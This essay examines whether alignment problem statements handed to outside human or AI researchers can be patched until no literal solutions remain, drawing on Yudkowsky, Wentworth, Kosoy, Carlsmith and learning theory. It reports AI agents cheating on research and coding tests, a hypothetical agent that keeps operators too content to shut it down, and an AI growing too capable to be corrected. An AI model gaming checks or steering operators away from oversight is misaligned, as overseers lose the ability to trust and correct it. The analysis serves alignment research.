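# Researchers as optimizers against an alignment problem statement: does closing loopholes one at a time converge?

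## Handing an alignment problem to outside researchers

AI alignment research looks for ways to build and deploy AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human oversight and control, according to *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Methods that work on present systems may not work on more capable ones.

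Alignment is a young field with fuzzy core concepts. Its researchers disagree about what exactly the problem is, and much of what they know is in informal arguments that take newcomers a long time to absorb. Some researchers therefore hope to state parts of the problem so precisely that a mathematician, an economist or an AI system could solve them without that background. But a solver who has only the written statement can meet its requirements without solving the intended problem. The writer can then fix the statement, and the next solver may find another gap. Whether these fixes ever end matters to anyone who plans to hand problems to outside researchers.

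### Why people want self-contained problems

When Elon Musk asked in February 2023 what to do about AI safety, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, answered that simply spending more money would not fix it. Researchers had not agreed on how to divide alignment into parts, the kind of agreement that lets volunteers write an encyclopedia or an operating system together.

One proposal from the same year took this idea to its extreme by cutting alignment into parts that an established science could take over, even if each part becomes harder. Its author suggested two parts. The first is an algorithm that takes any mathematically defined scoring function on strings of text and finds a string that beats the best any human or human organisation could find. The second is a purely mathematical definition of human values, to serve as the scoring function. The author hoped to state the first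 part so cleanly that the whole computer science community could work on it, but conceded that the definition still refers to humans, which keeps it from being pure mathematics, and that a solution to the first part alone could produce text with arbitrarily bad effects on the people who read it. The choice of where to cut also rested on intuition, so the proposal moved the need for judgement to whoever writes the problem rather than removing it.

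UK AISI has since funded a more modest version. Its alignment team's plan, set out in May 2025, was to sketch a safety case (a structured argument that a given system is safe), look for holes in it, turn each hole into a well-defined question in an existing field, and pay people in that field who did not yet work on alignment. UK AISI wrote that most of the resulting questions are "parallelizable and modular", meaning that a researcher can understand one without the full picture and work on it without waiting for progress on the others. The team thought the existing questions alone could occupy ten times as many theorists, but acknowledged that many items on its list were not yet concrete enough to work on.

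Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, made the same case to outside academics in an October 2025 keynote, which Edmund Lau wrote up as *Bringing more expertise to bear on alignment*. Irving estimated that the whole field had received a few thousand person-years of work, most of it on a handful of approaches. He argued that well-posed problems motivate scientists, so alignment researchers should write their problems in the language of each discipline and state what each formalisation captures and misses.

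The Alignment Project, a fund UK AISI launched in July 2025, drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and awarded 60 grants in its first round. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and total over £27 million, and a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* explains that the fund organised its research areas as sets of questions for particular disciplines. Most entries follow the same format: a summary, a paragraph on why the problem matters, numbered subproblems and a reading list.

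Some of these subproblems are much more self-contained than others. Several in UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* concern debate, a proposed training method in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. In one version, a key proof relies on an algorithm that needs exponential time. The institute suspects that no faster algorithm will work, and invites solvers to prove this or find a counterexample. A complexity theorist could settle that without holding any opinion about AI. A few entries later, the problem is to decide which formal definition of honesty would be useful. The solver has to decide what counts as useful before answering, and that depends on background that the text only sketches.

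Some theorists also want such problems. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist best known for quantum computing, offers his group as a "theory consulting shop" for alignment researchers. One of his examples came from Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center, a small theory non-profit. Neyman wanted to know how much a record of the training process helps in understanding a trained model, and whether a short digest of that record would help as much. In the complexity-theory version of the problem, the training data and randomness are a long string *x*, the trained model is the much shorter output *f*(*x*) of an efficiently computable function *f*, and the digest is a string about as short as the model. The question is whether one can always compute such a digest efficiently and then use it to work out everything about *f*(*x*) that is easy to work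 out from *x*.

Aaronson's candidate counterexample uses the arithmetic behind RSA encryption. If it holds up, it answers the question as posed, but with a function that looks nothing like the training of a neural network. Complexity theory cannot settle whether it also answers what Neyman wanted to know about trained models. Aaronson acknowledges this kind of gap. The great theorems on how a weak verifier can check a powerful prover all require a formal statement to verify, and he remarks that formalising "this AI will be nice and will do what I want" may be 90% of the problem.

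The newest reason for writing problems down is that machines can now work on them. Resolution, a non-profit that researchers from UK AISI and the research group Timaeus started in 2026, points to coding agents that can run experiments and to frontier models that do research mathematics, citing the refutation of Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Money is also less scarce than it was in 2023. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million of base funding from that philanthropic funder and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Resolution does not expect machines to supply judgement about which theorems are worth proving as easily, and it suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics.

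Cotton-Barratt (2026) argues in *Three types of automated alignment work* that AI agents are well suited to running experiments towards a given target, but that choosing the target is conceptual work with little verifiable signal of progress. Having many automated experiments would therefore make it more valuable to specify well the metrics that the agents are to improve. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call tasks "crisp" if experts can verify and agree on success, and "fuzzy" if they lack clear criteria. Writing a precise test for a fuzzy task makes it crisp, or at least look crisp.

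### An agent that never resists

Suppose a laboratory wants an assistant that works hard at its tasks and lets its operators shut it down at any moment. The laboratory sends a mathematics department the problem statement "design an agent that never resists being switched off." A mathematician there sends back an agent that does nothing, with a one-line proof that it meets the requirement because an agent that never acts never resists.

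The laboratory is the *setter*, the person or group that writes the text. The text, along with its acceptance test if it has one, is the *problem statement*. The mathematician is the *solver*, a role an AI system could also take. The *purpose* is what the setter wants a solution for, whether or not the problem statement captures it. In this case, the purpose is a useful assistant under its operators' control. The agent that does nothing is a *literal solution*, one that satisfies the problem statement but fails its purpose. The mathematician need not be lazy or hostile to produce it, since checking the trivial case first is good practice in mathematics.

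The laboratory now adds a clause requiring the agent to score at least 90 out of 100 on a set of office tasks. This clause is a *patch*, a change that excludes a failure already seen or foreseen. The score is a *proxy*, a measurable or written criterion that stands in for what the setter wants, in this case usefulness. Another solver then submits an agent that does well on the office tasks and never resists being switched off, but only because it gives its operators such steady good news that they never think of switching it off.

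Alignment researchers can hardly avoid using proxies. As Bowkis and colleagues point out, nobody can safely put an advanced system where it could do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. Instead, they have to use proxies such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, then judge what the results imply.

UK AISI anticipated the literal solution to one of its published problems. The institute worries that an AI system with many acceptable answers available will pick one that serves a harmful end. A natural remedy is to leave it less choice, for instance by accepting only answers whose text has a prescribed hash value (a kind of numerical fingerprint), but the system could reword its chosen answer until the hash matched. The institute included this warning in the problem and left the solver to work out what to restrict instead.

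How soon someone finds such a gap depends on the *optimization pressure*, meaning how strongly a search, an incentive or a selection among candidates favours whatever meets the criterion.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Yudkowsky described this sequence of patch and evasion for AI systems in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*. When programmers forbid an option, the nearest unblocked strategy is the most similar option that the prohibition does not cover. His main illustration is a thought experiment about an AI whose goal is human happiness. He assumes that the programmers have managed to install this goal, can see the AI's plans before it acts on them, and can still edit its goals. At first the AI organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. Then the programmers give it more computing power, and it begins to come up with other ways to make people happy.

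| What the AI plans next | How the programmers respond |
|---|---|
| Give people heroin | A penalty of 100 units of utility for any event in the category "the AI administers heroin to humans" |
| Give people cocaine | Penalties for the other drugs on the current list of prohibited substances |
| Develop a new happiness drug that is on no list | A broader category: the AI forcibly giving people any psychoactive drug |
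| Build a separate machine to give people heroin | The penalty now covers machines in general |
| Pay humans to give people heroin | The penalty now covers anyone who gives such drugs to people against their will, with care not to shut down the nicer parts of psychiatric hospitals |
| Run advertisements so that people take heroin voluntarily | A penalty for AIs that persuade humans to use drugs |
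| Alter human brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates, and look after the bodies | None: the AI has become too capable for anyone to edit it against its will |

Before that last step the AI had gone back to taking out the garbage, and all seemed well.

In round *i*, the AI has preferences Uᵢ, and the programmers reject Xᵢ, the best option it can reach. They add a penalty Pᵢ, which changes its preferences to Uᵢ₊₁, and the AI settles on something acceptable. Then its set of options grows. The best option is now Xᵢ₊₁, which resembles Xᵢ but differs by about enough to escape Pᵢ. Each patch works on the options within reach at the time but fails when new ones appear, so a period without problems after a patch is weak evidence that the patch is sufficient.

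Yudkowsky names three preconditions for this. One is a search for whatever meets a criterion, so that when one option is blocked, similar options still meet the criterion for the same reason. The standard case is an agent that chooses actions for their consequences, but other kinds of search also qualify.

The domain also has to be rich, meaning too complicated for anyone to be sure they have described all the relevant neighbours. Tic-tac-toe isn't rich, because if a player must avoid the centre square, one can check the whole board and confirm that no other square does the same job. Someone who bans heroin can't check every possible compound to confirm that none does the same job while falling outside the ban.

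The searcher must also lack a complete specification of what people value in that domain. Chess is far too complicated for humans to identify every good move, yet chess programs do not need endless patches, because the rules define exactly which final positions count as a win. Yudkowsky adds, however, that an early program that was bad at pursuing the win might keep throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board, and banning that could well lead it to throw the queen onto the left edge instead.

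Yudkowsky argues that an AI told to make people happy, but not in perverse ways, may not know what to exclude, because "perverse" is a short word for a very complicated set of outcomes. "Poisonous" is similar, since the set of molecules it covers has no simple boundary in chemical terms. If the AI already had the full concept of a low-value outcome, a single instruction would exclude all of them and no patches would be necessary, but a handful of labelled examples is unlikely to teach the concept to an AI that lacks it. He concludes that designers should restrict a system to strategies they have positively approved, rather than let it consider everything they have not yet thought to forbid.

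The argument so far concerns an imagined system. For real-world evidence, Yudkowsky turns to people who expect no penalty as long as they keep to the letter of the law. He writes that when the state outlaws a profitable practice, the result is very often a similar practice that is barely legal. He names no statute and gives no count. The tax schemes that most readers can think of don't establish how often this happens or whether legislators eventually close the loopholes.

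### From an AI's goal to a researcher's task

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, commented under the article that he broadly agreed but doubted that it mattered much. He thought nobody sensible would build a system to maximise something and then rule out the bad results one by one, because such a design looks doomed. In his view, if what we want is hard to define explicitly, we have to build a system that does not maximise an explicit definition.

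A designer of AI systems may have that option, but someone who sets a problem for outside researchers has it only in part, because a problem statement is an explicit definition and is meant for people without a background in alignment. The setter can still keep talking to the solver. UK AISI's Alignment Project, for example, offers grant holders an alignment expert to consult throughout their work. This probably prevents some solutions that fit the wording of the problem but miss its intent, though it also uses expert time that the hand-off was meant to save.

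Yudkowsky's preconditions don't require the searcher to be a machine, so we can check whether each holds when a researcher searches for a solution to a problem statement. A researcher does look for something that satisfies the text, but may also consider the text's purpose and reject an agent that does nothing, even if the text doesn't forbid it. The space of possible agent designs or definitions of honesty is surely closer in richness to chemistry than to tic-tac-toe, but some of the narrower questions in complexity theory may leave little room for evasion.

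A conjecture resembles checkmate in having an exact acceptance test, since a proof is either valid or not. But a chess player wants only checkmate, whereas the setter wants the proof as a means to a safe AI system, which the conjecture may describe badly. A problem statement can therefore be as exact as the rules of chess and still admit literal solutions, which satisfy its wording but not the setter's purpose. It is an open question whether a setter who patches the statement after each literal solution reaches *convergence*, the state in which a finite number of patches has left no literal solution that the solver can find.

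## The argument that researchers act as optimizers, and replies to it

The AI in Yudkowsky's thought experiment keeps finding new ways to drug people because it wants what the drugs bring about. A mathematician who answers a problem statement usually has no such drive, so anyone who expects literal solutions from outside researchers needs a separate argument. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The solver works from the problem statement, and the setter accepts whatever satisfies it.
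2. The problem statement is a proxy, so a submission can satisfy it and still fail its purpose.
3. A prize, a publication or the rule for accepting submissions favours whatever satisfies the text.
4. Literal solutions are easier to find than true solutions, meaning those that satisfy the text and also serve the purpose.
5. The submission that the setter accepts is therefore probably a literal one.
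6. A patch removes that submission and some of its neighbours, but the same pressure then acts on the new text, so the next accepted submission is probably literal too.

The argument assumes that the setter accepts whatever satisfies the text. This is true of an automatic grader or a contest with fixed rules, but not of a setter who reads each submission with the purpose in mind. Hardly anyone would dispute that a written alignment problem is a proxy for what the setter wants, except when the setter wants only the answer to a narrow conjecture.

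The argument depends most on the claim that literal solutions are easier to find, which has the least general support. The claim is plainly true when the literal solution is an agent that does nothing. It may be false for a sharp question in complexity theory, where finding any answer, useful or not, could take years. The last step needs more support than the others because it depends on how much each patch removes and on whether the setter notices the failure.

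### Three routes to a literal solution

Sometimes a solver exploits a loophole knowingly, submitting work that meets a prize's written criteria or gives a journal the theorem it wants, but that the solver knows is beside the point. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, describe researchers who set out to show how easily academic metrics can be gamed. They wrote six fake papers under an invented name, filled them with citations to their own work and put them on a university server. Once Google had indexed the papers, the researchers' *h*-indices (a score that rises with the number of well-cited papers) went up dramatically. AI agents also cheat on research tasks. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports that 2.4% of cases were detected as cheating and excluded.

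People can also start gaming a measure without deciding to. In *the natural state is goodhart*, the writer recalls helping a mentor think through a problem while the mentor snapped her fingers at every useful remark. The writer immediately noticed an urge to say whatever would bring the next snap instead of working on the problem. This is one person's anecdote, but most people who have sat an exam will recognise the urge.

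A solver can also try to serve the purpose of a problem statement and misunderstand it. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2023) illustrates this with a comedy sketch. A client asks a specialist for seven red lines, all strictly perpendicular, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The specialist explains that nobody can draw them, and the client concludes that it is possible in principle. Wentworth points out that even a well-meaning specialist may ignore the incoherent parts, do what seems most likely to be right, and guess wrong. In the laboratory's case, an engineer might take "switched off" to mean a power cut and prove that the agent always shuts down safely when the power fails, when the laboratory meant a person deciding to stop it.

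The remaining route is selection without intent, in which many solvers try in good faith and the setter accepts the first submission that passes. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* explains why this needs no malice, using the example of a genie who grants wishes as worded. The genie looks for options that score very high on the written criterion, and the criterion is unusually likely to overstate the true value of those options. Together, many solvers facing an acceptance test search in much the same way, even if none of them is looking for a loophole.

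Penalties and concern for reputation discourage gaming, and a phone call can clear up a misreading. These measures do little about the effect of selection. Even when only a small share of honest submissions are literal solutions, selection makes that share much higher among accepted submissions.

### Selection without intent, with invented numbers

The figures here are invented to show the mechanism. Suppose each submission, independently of the others, has probability *t* = 0.001 of being a true solution and *l* = 0.05 of being a literal one. The rest fail the acceptance test. The setter accepts the first submission that passes.

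Each submission passes with probability *t* + *l* = 0.051, so the setter waits for about 20 submissions on average before one passes. The probability that this submission is literal is *l*/(*l* + *t*) = 0.05/0.051, or about 98%. Recruiting more solvers makes the first pass happen sooner but doesn't change this probability.

Now suppose that each patch halves *l* and leaves *t* alone.

| Patches so far | Chance that a submission is literal | Chance that the first to pass is literal, if *t* = 0.001 | The same, if *t* = 0.00001 |
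|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 98% | 99.98% |
| 5 | 0.0016 | 61% | 99.4% |
| 6 | 0.00078 | 44% | 98.7% |
| 10 | 0.000049 | 4.7% | 83% |
| 12 | 0.000012 | 1.2% | 55% |
| 13 | 0.0000061 | 0.6% | 38% |

After six patches, the accepted submission is more likely to be a true solution, but it is still literal 44% of the time. Getting that figure below 5% takes ten patches. If true solutions are a hundred times rarer, it takes thirteen patches before the accepted submission is more likely to be true than literal. If no true solution exists, every submission that passes is literal, and adding patches only makes the setter wait longer for one. In that case, a submission passes about once in 164,000 tries after thirteen patches, and the setter may take the lack of passing submissions as a sign that the problem is hard and the statement is finally sound.

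The assumption that a patch halves the risk is arbitrary. A patch that names only one bad design might barely change *l*, while a better definition might remove most of it at once. Some patches also exclude true solutions, which lowers *t* and works against the setter.

Medical statistics has a well-known version of this calculation. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) defines *R* as the ratio of true to false relationships among those that a field tests. A statistically significant finding is more likely true than false only if the study's power (its chance of detecting a real relationship) times *R* exceeds the false-positive rate, usually 0.05. In the paper's example, researchers test 100,000 gene variants for a link with schizophrenia, and perhaps ten have one. With 60% power, a variant that just passes the test is about twelve times more likely to have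 a real link than it was before the test, but the probability is still only about 0.12%.

Ioannidis also considers a "null field", in which there is nothing true to find. If no nutrient affects a certain tumour but studies report links for sixty of them, the reported effects measure only the bias of the research. Similarly, if an alignment problem has no true solution, the setter would learn from accepted solutions only where the wording has gaps. The analogy is limited because many false positives in medicine are accidents of sampling, which repeating the study tends to expose, whereas a literal solution passes the same acceptance test every time.

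The calculation also assumes a fixed pool of solvers, but in real research the pool changes. Smaldino and McElreath observe that laboratories differ in their methods, that methods which yield more publications help researchers win jobs and grants, and that students and peers copy the methods of successful laboratories. These conditions are enough for a kind of natural selection. In their computer model no researcher cheats, yet selection for output makes methods worse and false discoveries more common, and replication slows the decline without stopping it. *Open science and modified funding lotteries* describes the conditions more briefly as a bottleneck in hiring and promotion and an exploitable metric that helps people get through it.

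Evidence from real laboratories supports the model only in part. Smaldino and McElreath gathered 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. Average power to detect small effects was only 0.24 and showed no sign of rising, although a widely cited paper had called for improvement in 1962. Bad practice therefore persisted despite repeated correction, as the theory predicts, but the reviews don't show it getting worse. If funders chose solvers by how many posed problems they had already "solved", people who habitually read problems literally might train the next generation of solvers, and *l* would rise from one problem to the next.

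Wentworth thinks something similar has already happened to alignment research. In his essay *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he imagines two newcomers. Alice spends a few months on a hard problem, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and moves to policy work. Bob spends the same months on an easier problem and gets small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Neither has done anything dishonest. Funders can easily see that Bob is making progress on something, but the effect of his work on humanity's survival is very hard to measure, so the field fills up with people like Bob.

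This argument consists of a model and a story, and Wentworth assumes that most alignment researchers work on the wrong things. One reviewer of the essay replied that much of what Wentworth complains about is sensible prioritisation of tractable problems, and that he gets checkable facts wrong, such as the technical background of people in a leading training programme. The reviewer also cited a remark that most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, but that a few people do good work anyway. This matters to a setter, who may need only one true solution but still has to recognise it among the others.

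### A client who cannot see the failure

That ability to recognise a good answer is the subject of Wentworth's earlier essay. He wrote it about handing alignment research to an AI, but most of it applies to human solvers too. In his view, the main limit on outsourcing intellectual work is the client's ignorance. Clients who could not do the work themselves often do not know what they need, which questions to ask or whether their request makes sense, and improving the expert does not change this.

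In his main example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the outcome of an action it has proposed. The model just continues the text the way such a question might continue on the internet. A colleague inspects the model's internals and confirms that it is only predicting text and not planning to deceive anyone, so the boss decides to trust the answer. The colleague is right, but the answer has nothing to do with whether people will be happy. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler, and thinks at least 30% of the people who want to outsource alignment to AI would catch this one.

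The same ignorance makes it hard to choose someone to solve the problem. Wentworth quotes the programmer and investor Paul Graham, who argued that people without good taste cannot recognise a good designer, and that portfolios and awards do not make up for this. A client who knows nothing about a subject is at least as likely to hire someone equally ignorant, or someone happy to hide the difficulties, as to hire an expert.

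The setter could try to make up for this by writing more carefully. Wentworth considers the software equivalent, a better user interface, and tells a story about an aircraft whose flap and landing-gear levers were identical and side by side. Pilots kept retracting the wheels as they came in to land, until someone put a small rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever. Good design prevents many such errors, but the designer has to know which ones to expect. Similarly, a setter can add a warning against the agent that does nothing only after thinking of it or seeing it.

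Wentworth's strongest point is that finding out what went wrong and fixing it works only for a client who can tell that something went wrong. In the example with invented numbers, two setters start with the same text and the same solvers. One accepts the first submission that passes, and has a 2% chance of holding a true solution. The other recognises every literal solution, patches the loophole and carries on, and has about a 65% chance of seeing a true solution among the first six submissions to pass.

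Anyone at the laboratory would notice that the first agent does nothing. The agent that keeps its operators content with steady good news is much harder to catch, because it scores well on the office tasks and its operators have no complaints. Researchers will write a patch for it only if someone asks why the operators never wanted to switch it off.

The setter of an alignment problem knows more than the client in the sketch. Someone who has spent years in the field should recognise many bad answers, and Wentworth expects partial understanding to help in proportion. But the setter hands the problem to specialists because they have skills the setter lacks. A setter with a background in machine learning may not be able to follow a fifty-page proof in complexity theory closely enough to see which assumption makes it work. Software can confirm that the proof is valid, but the setter must still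 judge whether that assumption is relevant to real AI systems.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Readers of the essay objected that people constantly delegate work they could not do themselves, and that most office jobs consist of this. Delegation works because it is often much easier to be confident that a job was done well than to do it.

Wentworth answered that in most such cases the client could have done the work themselves, is buying a standard product, or only wants to keep up appearances. He also gives more credit to standardisation, and to experts who notice when other experts go wrong, as doctors do, than to checking by the client. His uncle, who works in the septic business, once paid for a simple app to keep track of customers. He could see that the app was slow and full of bugs, but before paying he had no way to tell a competent developer from an incompetent one.

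One commenter proposed that sponsors could get around the need for expertise by offering a prize. A sponsor who knew nothing about rocketry could have offered $500 million for a Moon landing, because anyone can see whether the astronauts land and come back. This works only if non-experts can verify success, the sponsor can describe the desired result and credibly promise the reward, and somebody is able to achieve it. The commenter agreed that non-experts can't currently verify success in alignment, so the remaining disagreement was about how soon people could learn to do so.

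Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, made the more general case in her review of the essay. She accepts that an ignorant client can misunderstand an expert or believe a bad one without noticing. But she thinks Wentworth does not engage with the main source of hope, which is that validating an idea is easier than generating it. If that were mostly false, she argues, marketplaces of ideas would not work at all, and someone who had solved alignment could convince people no better than someone with a wrong solution. She does not think we live in such a world.

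Kosoy expects some value from outsourcing alignment research to AI if the people in charge move one step at a time, think hard about each proposal and have strong safeguards against deception, which nobody yet knows how to build. She warns that an AI trained to explain its answers clearly might do so on the training problems but not on alignment research, where its users cannot test the explanations. A reckless laboratory that asks its AI for a plan might also get a reckless one.

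Her principle makes a large difference to the calculation if the setter adds a check beyond the acceptance test. Suppose a reader who understands the purpose catches 90% of literal solutions and never rejects a true one. The chance that the accepted submission is literal then falls from 98% to 83%. A second, equally good reader lowers it to 33%, below the 44% left after six patches. Medical research offers some support for this approach. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) show in *Most Published Research Findings Are False* that replication raises the probability that a finding is true. They cite a survey of 166 reported links between genes and common diseases, each studied at least three times, of which only six held up consistently.

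The 33% figure is based on the assumption that the second reader catches 90% of what the first missed. Two alignment researchers with the same training may share a blind spot, in which case the second adds almost nothing. People who disagree about the field may make better checkers than close colleagues, but they are also more likely to disagree about what the purpose was.

Some kinds of research are easier to check than others. *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, a 2025 essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, distinguishes three kinds. In the first, a single number measures success, such as how well a model predicts text. In the second, "normal science", people ask vaguer questions about whether an experiment was well designed and what it means, but experiments and formal methods keep correcting their answers, and their record is good. In the third, conceptual research such as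 philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can do little except think and argue. Disagreements there last much longer, and Carlsmith considers the human record of evaluating such work fairly weak.

He is reasonably optimistic about automating alignment research that resembles normal science, and most worried about conceptual research. His examples of conceptual research include formalising the concepts that alignment depends on, which is what someone does when writing a problem statement. Making the statement more precise therefore makes the solver's work easier to check, but not the setter's.

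Carlsmith also points out that people usually evaluate work by the process behind it as well as the output. Someone who cannot follow a textbook on string theory may still trust it because of who wrote it. Researchers often have good evidence that a colleague is honestly trying to get things right, so they can read that colleague's work less suspiciously. The setter of an open contest lacks much of this evidence, because they may know nothing about an entrant except the entry.

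### What separates a researcher from a reward maximizer

A reward maximizer here means an agent that does whatever scores highest on its criterion and has no other reason to act. Human researchers differ from it in several ways. They read a problem statement for what the setter probably meant, and they can write to the setter and ask. A mathematician who claimed a large prize for an agent that does nothing would also damage their own reputation. And some researchers want AI to be safe for the same reasons the setter does. A researcher like that who notices the trivial answer will usually report it as a flaw in the question, so the setter gets a counterexample instead of a false solution.

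These differences mostly protect against deliberate gaming. Asking questions also reduces misreading, if the solver realises there is something to ask about. Reputation is a less reliable safeguard than it looks, because it depends on whose opinion counts. Among theorists, a correct proof of the stated theorem earns respect whether or not it helps build a safe AI system. Smaldino and McElreath quote a scientist who had sat on several hiring committees and could not remember anyone reading the candidates' papers. The committees judged candidates by the number of their publications and the standing of the journals.

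An AI solver can still largely infer what the problem setter intends. Language models routinely handle vaguely worded requests, and Carlsmith found the leading models of early 2025 better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates. But a model may not act on the intent it infers. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.7, a model from April 2026, tried to cheat on 45% of coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Those tasks correspond to a problem statement that has no true solution.

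An AI system can also ask questions, but only if somebody is there to answer, and people who run thousands of agents overnight do so partly to avoid being asked. Reputation matters much less, because a model has no career to protect, and its developer, who does, may never see the submission. A setter also cannot assume that an AI system shares the purpose of the problem, because much alignment research is trying to find out how to make AI systems share human purposes.

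AI solvers add new difficulties. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval pushes AI research toward looking right to reviewers more strongly than ordinary incentives push human research. The remaining mistakes will then mostly be ones that reviewers tend to miss, so a reader who catches 90% of literal solutions from people might catch far fewer from a model. Some mistakes will also be unlike human ones. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent tests whether a model is secretly scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", so the model can tell it is being tested. Copies of one model share weights and training data, so they tend to make the same errors, and a setter who uses one copy to check another may gain very little.

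In 2026 Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to these debates, distinguished two ways an AI system might fail to solve an alignment problem. It may try less hard to solve the problem than to look successful, or it may try as hard as it can but make innocent mistakes because it is not good enough. Dai suggests that lack of ability could be the more serious danger because it is harder to notice. Users can see poor effort even on fairly easy tasks, and complain about it. Once developers have fixed that, the models may seem well aligned and still give hard problems flawed solutions that look good both to people and to the models themselves.

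He offers this as a possibility, without data, but it fits the three routes closely. Better motives would remove most deliberate gaming and make a solver more willing to ask about an unclear passage. Selection would continue as before, because it depends on *t* and *l*, the chances that a submission is true or literal, and a solver's good intentions help only as far as they change those chances.

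## Theory: when repairing a statement one loophole at a time comes to an end

The invented numbers in the last section were based on the assumption that every patch halves the chance of a literal solution. A real patch may remove one bad design or nearly all of them, and how many it removes determines whether the repairs end. Learning theorists have studied similar loops for decades and have proved exact answers for simple cases.

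### The patch loop

Let *X* be the set of everything a solver could submit. The problem statement accepts a subset *S* of it, and the submissions that serve the purpose form a subset *T*. A literal solution is then a member of *S* outside *T*. One round of repair has three steps:

1. The solver returns some *x* from *S*.
2. The setter checks whether *x* is in *T*, and stops if it is.
3. If *x* is not in *T*, the setter writes a patch that forbids a set *P* containing *x*. The new statement accepts whatever was in *S* but not in *P*.

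The loop converges when every member of *S* that the solver can find is also in *T*. A setter could achieve this immediately by forbidding everything, so a useful repair must also leave some of *T* in *S*.

The number of rounds depends on how much *P* contains besides *x*. If each patch forbids only the submission that prompted it, the setter may need as many patches as there are literal solutions, which may be infinitely many. In the laboratory's case, forbidding agents that do nothing still allows an agent that blinks a light once an hour, while requiring useful work rules out both, along with many other idle designs that nobody has thought of.

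### Covering a cube

Suppose designs differ in *d* features, each measured from 0 to 1, so that every design is a point in a *d*-dimensional unit cube. In the worst case, every point in the cube is a literal solution and the true solutions lie elsewhere. The setter divides the cube into cells of side 0.1, which makes 10ᵈ cells, and after each failure forbids the cell that contains it.

| What one patch forbids | Patches needed with 2 features | Patches needed with 10 features |
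|---|---|---|
| A cell of side 0.1 | 100 | 10 billion |
| A cell of side 0.5 | 4 | 1,024 |
| Every design whose first feature lies in a given tenth of its range | 10 | 10 |

At one patch a day, 10 billion patches would take about 27 million years. Meanwhile, the solver has many neighboring cells to move to. A cell away from the edge touches eight others in two dimensions and 3¹⁰ − 1, or 59,048, in ten dimensions. This is one way to see why the nearest unblocked strategy is so hard to eliminate in a rich domain.

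A patch that refers to one feature and ignores the other nine works equally well in any number of dimensions, but the setter can write it only if they know which feature made the design bad. Similarly, if the purpose amounts to a list of *m* requirements, *m* patches are enough, provided the setter can tell which requirement a failure breaks and can write that requirement down in full.

The cube usually overstates how many cells are needed, because literal solutions rarely fill the whole space. If they vary in only two of the ten features, 100 small cells are again enough to cover them.

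### Halving a list of readings

A setter who patches cell by cell uses only the location of the last failure. Most setters know more, and may be able to list what their purpose could turn out to be. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, studied a learner who has such a list and wants to identify one unknown set on it. The learner asks *equivalence queries*, in which it proposes a set and receives either "yes" or a counterexample, an element that belongs to exactly one of the two sets. In the patch loop, the setter is the learner, the unknown set is *T*, and each version of the problem statement is a proposal.

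Suppose the purpose is one of a million candidate readings, each of which sorts all possible submissions into acceptable and unacceptable. The setter writes a statement that accepts a submission exactly when more than half of the remaining readings accept it. If someone finds a counterexample, at least half of the remaining readings were wrong about it, so the setter can cross them off. A million readings become at most 500,000, then 250,000, and after 19 counterexamples only one is left. A billion readings would take at most 29. Doubling the number of readings adds at most one more counterexample.

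Learning theorists call this the halving algorithm. Its weakness is that it requires keeping a list of the remaining readings, which Angluin notes is infeasible to do explicitly in most domains. Even if it were feasible, no mathematician would want a problem statement made up of a million readings and an instruction to take a vote.

In a simple case of the vote, the laboratory is unsure whether its purpose includes each of three requirements: that the agent does useful work, that it does not talk its operators out of switching it off, and that it leaves no copies running elsewhere. There are eight possible readings, one for each combination of requirements. A design that breaks only one requirement is acceptable under four of the eight, which is not a majority, so the majority statement allows only designs that meet all three. If the laboratory then sees a design that keeps a harmless backup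 copy and finds it acceptable, it drops the third requirement, which eliminates the four readings that include it.

Angluin shows that this also works when the purpose is a set of conditions that each mention at most *k* yes-or-no features. The learner starts with every such condition and deletes those that a counterexample shows to be too strict. With ten features and conditions that mention at most two of them, 441 corrections are enough. But this learner starts with the strictest possible text and relaxes it, while a setter who patches loopholes starts with a lax text and tightens it.

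### When the text has to take a fixed form

The halving algorithm works only if the learner can propose a set that is not on the list. In Angluin's simplest example the learner doesn't have that option, because exactly one string of *n* binary digits is acceptable and each proposal must name one string. A wrong guess eliminates only that string, so in the worst case the learner needs 2ⁿ − 1 queries. For *n* = 20 that is 1,048,575 queries, although the list is about as long as the earlier one that took 19 counterexamples.

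Angluin (1990), in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries*, points out that this difficulty disappears if the learner may also propose the empty set, because the only possible counterexample is then the unknown string. For a setter, this would mean publishing a statement that nothing satisfies and waiting for someone to object with a good design, which helps only if someone already has one.

To prove that other classes are hard, Angluin uses what she calls approximate fingerprints. For any proposal of reasonable length, there is an example that the proposal classifies one way and almost all possible targets classify the other way. Returning that example as the counterexample eliminates the proposal but only a tiny fraction of the targets, so the learner has to keep going for longer than any polynomial in the size of the problem.

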